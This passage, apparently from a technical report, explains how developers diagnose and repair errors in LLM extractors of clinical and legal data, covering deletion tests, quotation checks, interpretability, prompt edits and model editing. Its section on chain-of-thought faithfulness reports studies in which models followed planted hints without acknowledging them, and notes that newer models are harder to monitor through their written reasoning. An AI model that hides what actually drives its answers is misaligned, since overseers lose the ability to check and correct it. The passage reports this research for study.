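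Some systems run every document several times and take a vote. *TimeTox* uses three runs and judges that five would add little stability for 67% more cost. Voting helps when most runs are right. If an error appears independently in 20% of runs, a majority vote of three lowers its rate to about 10%, but if it appears in 80% of runs, voting raises the rate to about 90%. *TimeTox* also notes that voting cannot correct a bias that all the runs share.

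### Changing the text or the prompt

The developer can look for a stable cause by changing one part of the request and checking whether the error disappears. This kind of test suits the alcohol entry.

| Change | What it would mean if "severe" disappeared |
|---|---|
| Delete the line about cocaine | The model took the severity from that line |
| Move that line to the end of the note | The error depends on the two diagnoses being close together |
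| Remove the worked example from the prompt | The example had pushed the model towards "severe" |
| Add "Use null if the severity is unspecified" | The instructions had left the case open |

Each test needs several runs. If the original request produces the error 80% of the time, a request with an irrelevant change will still produce a correct reply 20% of the time. Five correct replies in a row would happen by chance only about once in 3,000 attempts.

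Editing a text can also change the model's reply for reasons unrelated to the suspected cause. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how often two small models gave different replies at temperature 0. The share of distinct outputs was about 24% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B when the input was repeated exactly, and 57% and 27% when it was altered. A developer should therefore also try changes that ought not to matter, such as deleting a line about the patient's diet. If that removes the error as often as deleting the cocaine line does, the first result is only weak evidence that the cocaine line caused the error.

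The same approach works for a whole collection of documents. Murin wrote three prompts for one schema. The first described the task in prose, the second asked the model to quote evidence before answering, and the third was a questionnaire. Two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used each prompt to fill in 17 fields from hospital discharge summaries with "yes", "no" or "not documented".

Agreement between the prompts was moderate, with a median of 0.69 for one model and 0.68 for the other, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the disagreement disappeared when Murin merged "no" with "not documented". The prompts had mostly led to the same answer about whether a finding was present, but not about whether to record "no" when the note didn't mention it. This suggests that the cause was the schema's distinction between "no" and "not documented", which a single wrong entry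 could not have shown.

Another field gave the main reason for admission, chosen from 47 categories. Changing the prompt altered the answer for about one note in eight, whereas changing the model altered it for nearly half. A developer who rewords the prompt for this field may therefore be working on the less important factor. Murin had no answer key, however, so the experiment shows what the output depends on but not which version is right.

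Deletion tests can miss a cause that appears twice in the note. If the note also says "severe withdrawal", the model might use either phrase, so deleting only one would change nothing. Missing entries are even harder to diagnose, as they are with rules, because the developer must guess which part of the prompt or note kept the model from finding the right value.

### Checking a quotation against the text

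Many developers require the model to quote the passage that supports each entry, and use ordinary code to search the document for that quotation. In the alcohol case, the search would flag an invented quotation such as "severe alcohol use disorder" but accept "severe cocaine use disorder". A person or another program would still have to notice that the passage is about the wrong drug.

Not all models follow such a requirement reliably. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured how often models back clinical claims with verbatim quotations, in three rounds with the same settings. GPT-4.1 mini did so for 35–39% of its claims, Claude Haiku 4.5 for 56–59%, Claude Sonnet 5 for 93–94% and GPT-5 mini for 98–100%.

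Piccioli and colleagues tested a program that checked a model's legal citations against the source judgment. The program first looked for each citation in the judgment, ignoring spaces and punctuation. If that failed, it converted the references in both texts to standard identifiers and compared those. If that also failed, it looked for the document's number with the right year within 100 characters. Experts had judged 31 of the model's 264 citations to be hallucinated. The program removed 29 of these and 7 valid citations, which cut the share of hallucinated citations from 11.7% to 0.9%. It missed two citations that named the wrong court because their number and year appeared in the judgment.

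Most of the hallucinated items were supposed legal principles. Of these, 12 did appear in the judgment, but they were ordinary legal concepts that the model had misclassified as principles. A text search would have accepted them, so the experts listed 182 recognised principles, and the program rejected any others. Excluding principles, only 4.7% of the citations had initially been hallucinated.

Even after the check, the experts considered more than a quarter of the citations irrelevant to the issue. Most of these did appear in the judgment, but the program could confirm only that the judge had cited a case, not that the case had helped to settle the issue.

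Even if a quotation appears in the note and supports the entry, it does not show what caused the entry. If the schema lists the severity first and the evidence last, the model writes "severe" before it writes the quotation, so writing the quotation cannot have influenced that choice. Putting the evidence first, as in Murin's second prompt, makes such an influence possible but does not guarantee it, because the model might still base the severity on another line. The developer can test this by changing the quoted passage in the note and checking whether the severity changes too.

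Quotations also don't help find missed entries, because an entry the model never wrote has no quotation to check. Missed entries were the larger problem in the Italian judgments. Only 4 of the 78 issues the model extracted were absent from the judgments, but the model missed many more issues than that.

### Asking the model for its reasons

A developer can ask the model why it recorded the disorder as severe. The model might generate the explanation that the note describes heavy daily drinking. This is a sensible reason, but the model produces explanations in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process requires them to be faithful, meaning that they report what actually caused the output.

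Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this text can influence the answer, because the model processes it before generating the answer. Researchers have used two main methods to test whether it does.

In one kind of test, researchers add a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint has influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) credits this method to Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and to Chen and colleagues in 2025, who both found that models often follow a hint without mentioning it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Anthropic in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25% of the time.

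*Why Models Know But Don't Say* also reports that 12 open-weight reasoning models, tested with six types of hint, mentioned the hint in 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. A developer who stores only the final answer may therefore lose most of the useful information. The percentages come from keyword searches, so they count any mention of a hint, even if the model did not say that it had relied on the hint.

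The other kind of test alters the chain of thought. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut it short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same despite an inserted mistake, the written reasoning probably did not determine it. The researchers found signs of unfaithful reasoning, especially in larger models. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this work, describes faithfulness as depending on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

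Work from 2025 found that the chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. The reasoning should therefore be more informative about a calculated date than about a tumour size copied from a report, since a model can copy a number without writing anything first. This is only an inference, because the experiments used questions with hints, not extraction tasks. A 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues reports that models often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* compares how important single reasoning steps seem with how much they affect the answer.

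Reading an LLM's chain of thought to find the cause of an error may become less useful as models improve. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

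An explanation can also be called "faithful" because it matches the document. Piccioli and colleagues had their model explain why the judge cited each case, and the experts rated about 80% of these explanations as faithful, meaning that they matched the judge's use of the case. Such explanations are useful to a lawyer but do not show why the model selected the case.

An LLM's stated reason for an error is still useful because it is easy to get and suggests what to test. If the stated reason is that "severe" came from the line below, the developer can delete that line, rerun the extraction and see whether "severe" still appears in the output.

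### Scoring the influence of each word

Feature attribution scores each word of the input for its influence on a chosen part of the output. The simplest version hides one word at a time and measures how much the probability of that part falls. These invented figures show what this method might produce for the alcohol entry.

| Hidden word | Probability of "severe" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | – |
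| "severe" | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| "disorder" (first line) | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| "cocaine" | 0.90 | −0.09 |
| "unspecified" | 0.93 | −0.12 |

The scores would confirm that the severity came from the second line. They would also show that "cocaine" and "unspecified" made the error slightly less likely, since hiding either makes "severe" more probable. This method automates the deletion test and needs one run per word, or about 10,000 runs for the longest VA note. Other versions calculate all the scores at once from the model's parameters, which users of a commercial model normally cannot access.

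Even accurate scores explain little, because "severe" would also get a high score if the model had correctly extracted the cocaine disorder. The table shows which word the model used, but not why the model attached it to alcohol. The scores may also be inaccurate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for thousands of comparisons.

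Meloux and colleagues argue that research on neural networks has the same problem. Feature attribution and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing to explain. Meloux and colleagues propose treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, with a margin of uncertainty, and testing it against alternatives. For the alcohol entry, the developer could compute the same scores with a randomly initialised copy of the model. If "severe" still stood out, its score would be weak evidence of what the trained model had learned.

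### Looking inside the model

The most demanding method is to examine the model's activations, the numbers it calculates for each token as it processes the text. Anything the model has computed about the note must be in these numbers, even if it doesn't appear in the reply. Researchers try to find out what the numbers represent, then change some of them to see whether the output changes.

The closest published work concerns facts a model learned in training, not values it reads in a document. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched off individual neurons (the small units that make up a network) in Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron makes the name "John" more likely both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong,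 but these neurons mostly represented concepts related to that fact.

When a model hallucinates, it may supply a typical value from what it learned in training. The results suggest that researchers could see some of the process that produces this value, but would not find a single faulty part comparable to a word list with a missing unit. The results are less relevant to the alcohol entry, in which every word came from the note.

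Another approach translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction because, as Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so descriptions cannot be checked directly. The trained systems recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

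The method has helped trace at least one error to its source. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English requests in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the users for non-native speakers of English. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the requests into English but left the responses in the original language.

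The researchers also tested whether the descriptions reflect something that affects the output. When the model was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its activations mentioned rabbits. They changed the rabbits to mice, turned both versions of the description back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time, sometimes with odd results.

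The descriptions can contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, they may mention a king who does not appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for general themes and putting more trust in claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens. The false details are a serious limitation for extraction, where errors usually concern details such as numbers, dates or drug names. A description might show that the model was representing a severe addiction at the word "alcohol" but still name the wrong substance.

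Major laboratories have moved away from trying to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes how their team at Google DeepMind moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they can measure progress. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main line of defence.

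Nick Cammarata of Goodfire is more optimistic, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. In Cammarata's view, neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts largely because of flaws in early network designs and weak tools. Shone and Dunlap's results give this some support, since a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. But even if every neuron had a clear meaning, explaining one wrong entry would require working out how a great many neurons combined on a particular note.

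All this work requires access to the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained translators for popular open models, so a hospital that runs one of these models could try them. Customers of a closed model usually have to rely on the other methods.

### Checking, explaining and repairing

The methods differ in how well they help someone check whether an entry is right, explain why the model produced it, and identify what to change to repair the system.

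| Method | Is the entry right? | Why did the system produce it? | What should the developer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the surrounding code | Only whether the system stored the reply correctly | Yes, if the fault is in the code or clearly in the prompt | Yes, in the same cases |
| Repeat the request | No, but unstable entries deserve a second look | Shows whether chance played a part | Suggests voting if most runs are right |
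| Change the text or prompt | No | Yes, often | Yes, for prompts and schemas |
| Check a quotation | Partly, and not for missed entries | No | No |
| Ask for reasons | No | Suggests causes to test | Suggests changes to test |
| Score the words | No | Partly | Rarely |
| Examine activations | No | Partly, for experts with access | Rarely, though it has exposed faulty training data |

Checking is the easiest to automate because a program can compare an entry with the text without any information about the model. In the alcohol case, a quotation check could catch the error, and a deletion test could show that "severe" came from the line about cocaine. The developer would still have to choose between adding an instruction, adding another worked example and writing code that rejects a severity taken from a different line. All three fixes are consistent with the explanation, and only a test on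 other notes would show which corrects the error without causing new ones.

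## Correcting an LLM extractor

Each of the three possible repairs for the false alcohol entry takes a few hours at most, but they differ in how many other entries they might change. The table lists these repairs and the other places where people can correct an LLM extractor. The times are rough and don't include testing.

| Place | Possible repair | Who can make it, and how fast | What else it can change |
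|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Record a severity only if the note gives it for that substance" | Anyone who knows the subject; minutes | Any entry from any document |
| Field description | The same sentence, attached to the severity field | Anyone who can edit the schema; minutes | Mostly that field, but possibly any entry |
| Worked examples | A note with two substances and the correct entries | Anyone who knows the subject; minutes to hours | Any entry from any document |
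| Text splitting | Cut long notes at headings, so that related lines stay together | A programmer; hours | Any document that the program now cuts differently |
| Output checks | Reject a severity quoted from another diagnosis | A programmer; hours | Only entries that fail the check |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on corrected notes | An engineer with labelled notes and access to training; days or more | Everything the retrained model does |
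| Parameter editing | Change selected numbers inside the model | A researcher with the model's parameters; minutes per edit | Everything the edited model does |

A prompt edit can affect any part of the output, unlike an edit to an AQL rule. For example, adding a sentence about severity might change which substances the model finds. Developers can still measure these effects with the fix rate and breakage rate used for rules.

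### Instructions and field descriptions

Most repairs start with the instructions, because a doctor or lawyer can edit them without a programmer. In *From Chaos to Clarity* (2026), a specialist in anticoagulant drugs reviewed 50 papers and treated recurring extraction errors as gaps in the specification. The revisions added an explicit "none" for outcomes that a study had not measured and rules for distinguishing a study's subject from topics mentioned only as background.

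Stressing that a field is important gives the model no such information. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) describes a prompt for ultrasound reports that named the seven most critical fields. Mean accuracy was 88.8% with this prompt and 87.0% with the generic one, a small difference compared with the variation between reports.

A field description is a short text attached to one field of the schema. The model receives it with the prompt, so the description can also contain instructions. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, describes a category that kept failing however the definition was worded. Moving the same text from the schema to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, immediately improved the results.

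Lin then tested the effect of placement by having models sort 48 short workplace messages into four kinds of argument. The categories had invented names such as "tomil", so models could learn what they meant only from the definitions. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. The table shows accuracy for models with reasoning mode off.

| Model | Definitions in system prompt | Definitions in schema | Right in prompt, wrong in schema | In schema, with a reasoning field |
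|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 73% | not reported |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 54% | 7% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 83% | 66% | 98% |

The third column matters most for repairs. Claude Haiku's 7% is far below chance, so the model must mostly have followed the wrong definitions in the schema. A developer who corrects a definition in the prompt but forgets an older copy in the schema may therefore see little improvement, or a new mix of errors. Lin recommends keeping each definition in one place.

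The last column shows the effect of making the model fill in a free-text reasoning field before the label, which helped more than moving the definitions did. The test had one task and few messages, but it shows that the effect of the same sentence can depend on its position and on the model.

### Worked examples and the fluoropyrimidine study

A developer can also turn past errors into worked examples. Wu, Kreider and colleagues did this in *Automated extraction of fluoropyrimidine treatment and treatment-related toxicities from clinical notes* (2026). Fluoropyrimidines are chemotherapy drugs that can damage the heart and the skin of the hands and feet. Clinical experts annotated 236 notes from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. The researchers then used Llama 3.1 8B to classify whether each sentence mentioned the drugs, one of three kinds of heart problem, or a treatment for the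 skin condition.

The original prompt described the task, listed relevant terms and asked for "yes" or "no" with an explanation, but gave no examples. For heart failure, the list included "bilateral leg edema" (swelling in both legs), yet the model answered "no" to a sentence about "bilateral lower extremity edema". The researchers wrote an example that explained step by step why such a sentence counts, and added it to the prompt. They did the same for other recurring errors.

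Wu and colleagues divided the data into five parts. In each of five rounds, they collected errors from four parts, revised the prompt, and tested it only on the fifth. Testing it on the notes that supplied the examples would have shown little about its performance on new notes. A smaller risk remains, because every note served as training data in four rounds. Someone who revised all five prompts could have remembered errors from one round when revising the prompt for a round that tested on the same notes.

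Revising prompts on the test examples can greatly raise measured accuracy. In one experiment on automatic prompt revision in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026), accuracy was 95.3% when the revising model received the test examples as feedback and 73.4% when it did not. *From archive to resource* (2026), which extracted data from old reports at Bayer and Roche, refined its prompts on the reports labelled as the test set until people had validated every entry. This is a reasonable way to build a system, but accuracy on those reports does not measure how well it would do on others.

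The table gives the F1 scores for the cancer notes, with the number of cases that Wu and colleagues list for each category.

| Category | Cases | Rules | Llama, original prompt | Llama, corrected prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug treatment | 8 | 1.000 | 0.889 | 1.000 |
| Arrhythmia | 14 | 0.938 | 0.970 | 0.987 |
| Heart failure | 11 | 0.967 | 0.727 | 0.889 |
| Heart valve problems | 9 | 0.928 | 0.829 | 1.000 |
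| Treatments for the skin condition | 25 | 0.782 | 0.891 | 0.986 |
| Average for the four toxicity categories | – | 0.904 | 0.854 | 0.965 |

The correction clearly helped, and it worked with a small model that a hospital can run itself. The perfect score for drug treatment is less impressive than it looks, because it rests on eight cases and the rules had already reached it, since the task is mostly recognising drug names. Wu and colleagues attribute the perfect scores to labels that depend mainly on keywords within one sentence. For heart failure, the corrected prompt still missed a fifth of the cases, while the rules found all of them.

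The study does not report how many right answers the corrections turned wrong. There can have been none where the final score is 1.000, but the other three categories could contain some. Each category has its own prompt, so an example about swollen legs cannot change an answer about heart rhythm. Any developer can isolate corrections in this way by giving each field a separate request, but must then send every text to the model several times.

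Adding an example also changes the order of the examples, which can itself affect accuracy. *Order Matters* (2025) cites a 2021 experiment in which reordering the examples alone changed GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points, and later work in which order mattered about as much as the choice of examples. According to *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), the best order for one model is often not the best for another, although models that can process hundreds of examples at once are much less sensitive to order.

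### Text splitting and output checks

Some errors cannot be fixed by changing the prompt. In *From archive to resource*, the Bayer and Roche pipelines returned a quotation, page number and section name with every value, which helped reviewers distinguish errors in text preparation from errors in the instructions. In one case, the program had left out title pages, which contained the name and location of the test facility, so rewording the prompt could not have recovered these details. Changing how a program selects or splits text affects every document whose pieces change, but a developer can list those documents in advance by comparing the old and new pieces.

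Output checks are the most local repair. A check that rejects impossible dates, for example, leaves every entry with a possible date unchanged. Output checks can still reject correct values, so the fix and breakage rates apply to them too. The program that checked citations in Italian tax judgments had a fix rate of 94% and a breakage rate of 3%.

A system can also send a rejected answer back to the model with a description of the fault. *PARSE* (Shrimal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at Amazon. It checks that no required field is missing, that each value occurs in the text, and that values follow format rules. A second component has an LLM rewrite the schema, mostly by flattening nested fields and expanding descriptions. The table shows accuracy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with each component alone and with both.

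| Texts | Neither | Rewritten schema | Checks and retries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail conversations | 75.5% | 79.8% | 88.6% | 91.7% |
| Dialogues about bookings, banking and similar tasks | 90.9% | 92.7% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| Web pages | 25.7% | 33.5% | 90.8% | 93.0% |

Checks helped more than better descriptions on all three datasets. The large gain on web pages probably came more from fixing missing fields and badly formatted values, which a program can detect easily, than from better understanding. Checking that a value occurs in the text would wrongly reject a correct inference, such as the year 2032 from "the next year". Checks of this kind would also miss a severity that the model had copied from the wrong diagnosis, unless somebody wrote a rule for that case.

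### What prompt edits break

Mitra and Mahmud had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models in up to three rounds, then counted repairs and breakages by comparing the original and final prompts on unseen test items. The tasks were deciding whether evidence is hearsay under US law, following formatting instructions, and removing private details from a request. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

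| Task | Model | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay | GPT-4o mini | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 35 (26%) |
| Hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | 7 of 14 (50%) | 6 of 35 (17%) |
| Formatting | GPT-4o mini | 6 of 25 (24%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Formatting | GPT-4.1 Mini | 12 of 24 (50%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |
| Privacy | GPT-4o mini | 7 of 17 (41%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| Privacy | GPT-4.1 Mini | 10 of 21 (48%) | 0 of 17 (0%) |

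In the first row, accuracy fell by one item, although 17 answers changed. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the new prompt made almost no difference.

These rates probably overstate the damage from adding one sentence. The first rewrite changed an average of 4.3 of the prompt's five sections. Mitra and Mahmud also tested unchanged prompts and confirmed that some answers change between runs. None of the tasks is extraction in the strict sense.

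Extraction projects report similar side effects. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes how an LLM revised the guidelines for finding diseases in ten documents. The first revision targeted seven missed mentions of disease classes. The revisions fixed targeted errors but also led the model to mark phrases that were not diseases. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2026), coding agents wrote prompts for labelling conversations with students. One revision overcorrected an earlier error and lowered agreement with the reference labels from 0.85 to 0.78. In another case, an agent shortened the prompt to save money, which made the output format unreliable.

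An edit that improves one task can make another much worse. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general-purpose rules to prompts for Qwen 2.5 7B. The number of extraction cases that passed every check rose from 4 of 30 to 22. When the model had to answer questions from supplied documents with citations, the number of passing cases fell from 26 of 30 to 9. The extraction gain came largely from getting the model to return JSON without extra text, and the test cases were synthetic. Still, a team that uses the same standard instructions in several systems should test all of them after changing those instructions.

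Editing a prompt can change an LLM's answers even when the meaning stays the same. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) found this for formatting choices, and using larger models or adding examples did not remove the effect. *PromptPrism* (2025) reports that reordering the parts of a prompt had significant effects, but changing the characters that separate them did not. Neither change significantly affected DeepSeek-R1.

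In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) had an LLM paraphrase each prompt and counted how many answers changed. They found that more accurate prompts were not always more stable. When they selected prompts for both accuracy and stability, fewer answers changed, though accuracy sometimes fell modestly.

Some projects restrict edits to limit the damage. *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (2026) describes a program that may add or change at most two sentences per step. It may not alter the fields or the output format, or mention anything specific to one paper. Murin let an LLM rewrite the questionnaire-style prompt for discharge summaries where its answers systematically differed from those of the other two prompts. These disagreements fell from 547 to 75 over two rounds.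 The program rejected any rewrite that renamed or removed a field or produced a value outside the permitted set. Such restrictions protect the form of the output, but a rewrite that meets them could still make correct answers wrong.

### Model updates and regression tests

An extractor can change without any edit by its developer. Many companies use a model through a provider's interface, and the provider may replace that model. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023) studied such updates for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models on the task of recognising toxic comments. After one update, the better of two prompts became 8.7 percentage points worse than the other. Mitra and Mahmud cite its findings that 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong across updates, and that some correct predictions usually became wrong even where overall accuracy improved.

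GPT-3.5 is obsolete, but newer models still respond differently to the same prompt. When Murin gave both sizes of GPT-5.4 the same prompt, their agreement on the "yes", "no" or "not documented" fields was only 0.32 to 0.43, compared with almost 0.7 when one model was given different prompts. Replacing the model can therefore change the output much more than rewriting the prompt.

Developers usually prevent silent updates by fixing the model version. Providers often offer an alias, which refers to whatever version is current, and a dated name, such as the `gpt-5.4-2026-03-05` that Murin used, which refers to one version. A dated name works only until the provider retires that version. A hospital that keeps a copy of an open-weight model can use the same version for as long as it has a computer that can run it. In both cases the developer also needs to record the prompt, schema, examples and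 settings, because a change to any of them can alter the output.

When the version has to change, a regression test shows the effects. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen set of important cases and past failures that is tested automatically whenever the model, the prompt or the document collection changes. Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases, stored and versioned with the prompt. These tests work much like those for rules, with two complications.

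An LLM's output can vary between runs of the same prompt, so the developer needs to run the old prompt at least twice to learn how much it varies. If repeated runs of the old prompt already change 3 of 100 entries, a new prompt that changes 4 has not shown any effect. Anyone can rerun a set of rules on 160,000 abstracts after every edit, but doing this with an LLM takes far more computing and may be too expensive. The developer then has to rely on a smaller test, which can miss rare errors that the edit introduces.

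### Fine-tuning and parameter editing

Fine-tuning continues the model's training on labelled examples of the task. A common version, LoRA, keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Training may take only hours, but collecting and checking the labels usually takes longer. Some providers offer fine-tuning for their closed models, and anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune an open one.

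Fine-tuning is better suited to correcting a consistent pattern of errors, such as failing to follow a convention about where a phrase ends, than a single wrong entry. But the developer cannot read what the model has learned, and if one training label is wrong, removing its effect means training again. The model may also overfit its training documents, as with the fine-tuned BioMistral coder, which did much worse at a second hospital.

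Parameter editing is meant to change one thing a model has learned without retraining the model. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) summarises the main methods. ROME (2022) locates a fact in a small part of the network and changes it there. MEMIT (2023) makes many such edits at once, and AlphaEdit (2025) is designed to stop successive edits from interfering with each other.

Early evaluations of model editing reported success rates of around 96%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that the tests had been too easy. The testers fed the edited model the correct preceding tokens as it answered, so an early mistake could not lead to later ones. They also cut off the answer at the length of the correct one, which hid any false statements that followed. When Yang and colleagues let the model answer normally and had another LLM judge the result, average success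 across six methods was 38.5% for Llama 2 7B. The table shows four of these methods.

| Method | Success, earlier kind of test | Success, realistic test | Success after 1,000 edits | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| A form of fine-tuning | 100.0% | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| GRACE, which stores edits outside the original parameters | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100.0% |

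The last two columns concern edits made one after another, as a developer would make them. None of these methods corrected errors without changing other answers.

A later paper, *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026), tested how edited models choose between what they remember and what a document says. After 1,000 cautious LoRA edits, Qwen2.5 7B did exactly as well as before on a general knowledge test. But when it answered questions about unedited facts using a mixture of correct and misleading documents, its accuracy fell from 59% to 47%. With MEMIT it fell to 45%. The usual tests of editing missed this damage because they check answers to questions, not how the model uses documents. The damage is particularly serious for an extractor, which has to take its entries from the document it is given.

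Most extraction errors are also poor targets for these methods. If a model did not connect the brand name Xeloda with capecitabine, an edit might help, but so would adding "Xeloda" to a list in the prompt. When a model attaches a severity to the wrong substance, there is no false stored fact to edit. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* reports that attempts to edit a way of judging, rather than a fact, worked only partially. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found that even edits of facts that seem successful often exploit shortcuts, which tests with negated statements expose. According to *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* (2025), parameter editing remains largely confined to research.

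### Whether a prompt is a rulebook

An LLM extractor arguably has editable rules too, written in English instead of a pattern language. The instruction "Record a severity only if the note gives it for that substance" looks like a rule. A doctor who has never programmed can read it, disagree with it and change it, but most doctors could not do the same with a JAPE grammar. Teams can also store prompts, compare versions and record the reason for each change. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends a "prompt codebook" that combines the guidelines for human annotators with the exact prompts and settings.

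Writing prompts as rules can also help. In *From Tool to Teammate*, prompts with explicit, ordered decision rules reached an agreement of 0.83 on one kind of label, while a prompt with looser guidance stayed at 0.53.

But the text of a prompt does not determine what the extractor will do. The same prompt gives different results on different models, and *Best Practices* warns developers to regard a prompt as tailored to the model they wrote it for. Even on one model, two prompts with the same meaning can give different results. A pattern rule also needs a program to run it, and may depend on a trained tagger, but once those are fixed, the rule's definition determines which words match. With an LLM, even when the prompt and model are fixed, the developer still has to find out by experiment what "gives it for that substance" will cover.

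The model may not be using the written definition. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence that LLMs can rely on a category's name, or on what they already associate with it, instead of the definition they received. An extractor with a field called "heart failure" might work well by relying on the name, but if a hospital then changed the definition, the answers might stay the same. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) points out that agreement with human labels does not show whether a model follows the supplied rules.

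A developer can test whether a model follows its written definitions by swapping the definitions of two categories, which should swap the model's answers too. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) proposes simpler tests that need no labelled data, such as giving the model an example copied from its own instructions and checking that it returns the stated label, or changing the order of the categories. In Lin's results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 classified every message correctly when the categories had invented names, which they could only have done by using the definitions. However, GPT-5.5 lost 27 points when a second set of definitions contradicted the first. In a rule language, a conflict between two rules normally has a documented outcome.

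People do not apply written guidelines uniformly either. *When F1 Is Not Enough* cites a political science codebook on which independent coders reached an agreement of only about 0.43, where 1 is perfect. Some of the unpredictability therefore comes from ordinary language, and clearer wording would reduce it. A prompt is more like an office's guidelines for its staff than like a program. Both prompts and guidelines are easy to correct, but someone has to check the resulting work to learn whether the correction took effect.

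It is still unclear how much worse prompt edits are than rule edits in practice, because no study appears to have given prompt writers and rule writers the same list of errors and counted what each group fixed and broke. Wu and colleagues came closest, building their rules and corrected prompts from the same training notes, but they report scores only for the finished rules, so the effect of any revision to them is unknown. In separate measurements, the best single edit to IBM's rules for names removed over half of the wrong names and under 2% of the right ones, while the rewritten hearsay prompt for GPT-4o mini fixed 57% of wrong answers and made 26% of right ones wrong. This difference could come as much from the tasks as from the type of system, since the rule edit was a single filter on a task with many similar errors and the prompt edit was a complete rewrite on a legal question.

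## Direct comparisons of rule-based and LLM extractors

Several research groups have built a rule-based extractor and an LLM extractor for the same texts and scored both against the same answer key. Neither was better in every study. LLMs did better on farm interviews and on reports from a German memory clinic, for example, while rules did better on short messages from diabetes patients. The studies' designs explain much of the difference in results.

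### Nine farm interviews

Kwak and colleagues scored both their systems and analysed their errors. They used nine recorded interviews with American farmers, three each about pork, crops and dairy. The interviews lasted 28 minutes on average and ran to about 4,700 words. Speech recognition software transcribed the recordings, and both systems started from the same corrected transcripts.

The rule-based system first found field names, such as "capacity of those barns", and possible values, such as "1200". A farmer may give a number several turns after the question, so further rules searched back through the conversation for a field that fitted the value. These rules allowed only certain pairings. The word "nursery", for instance, could go with barn capacity but not manure storage.

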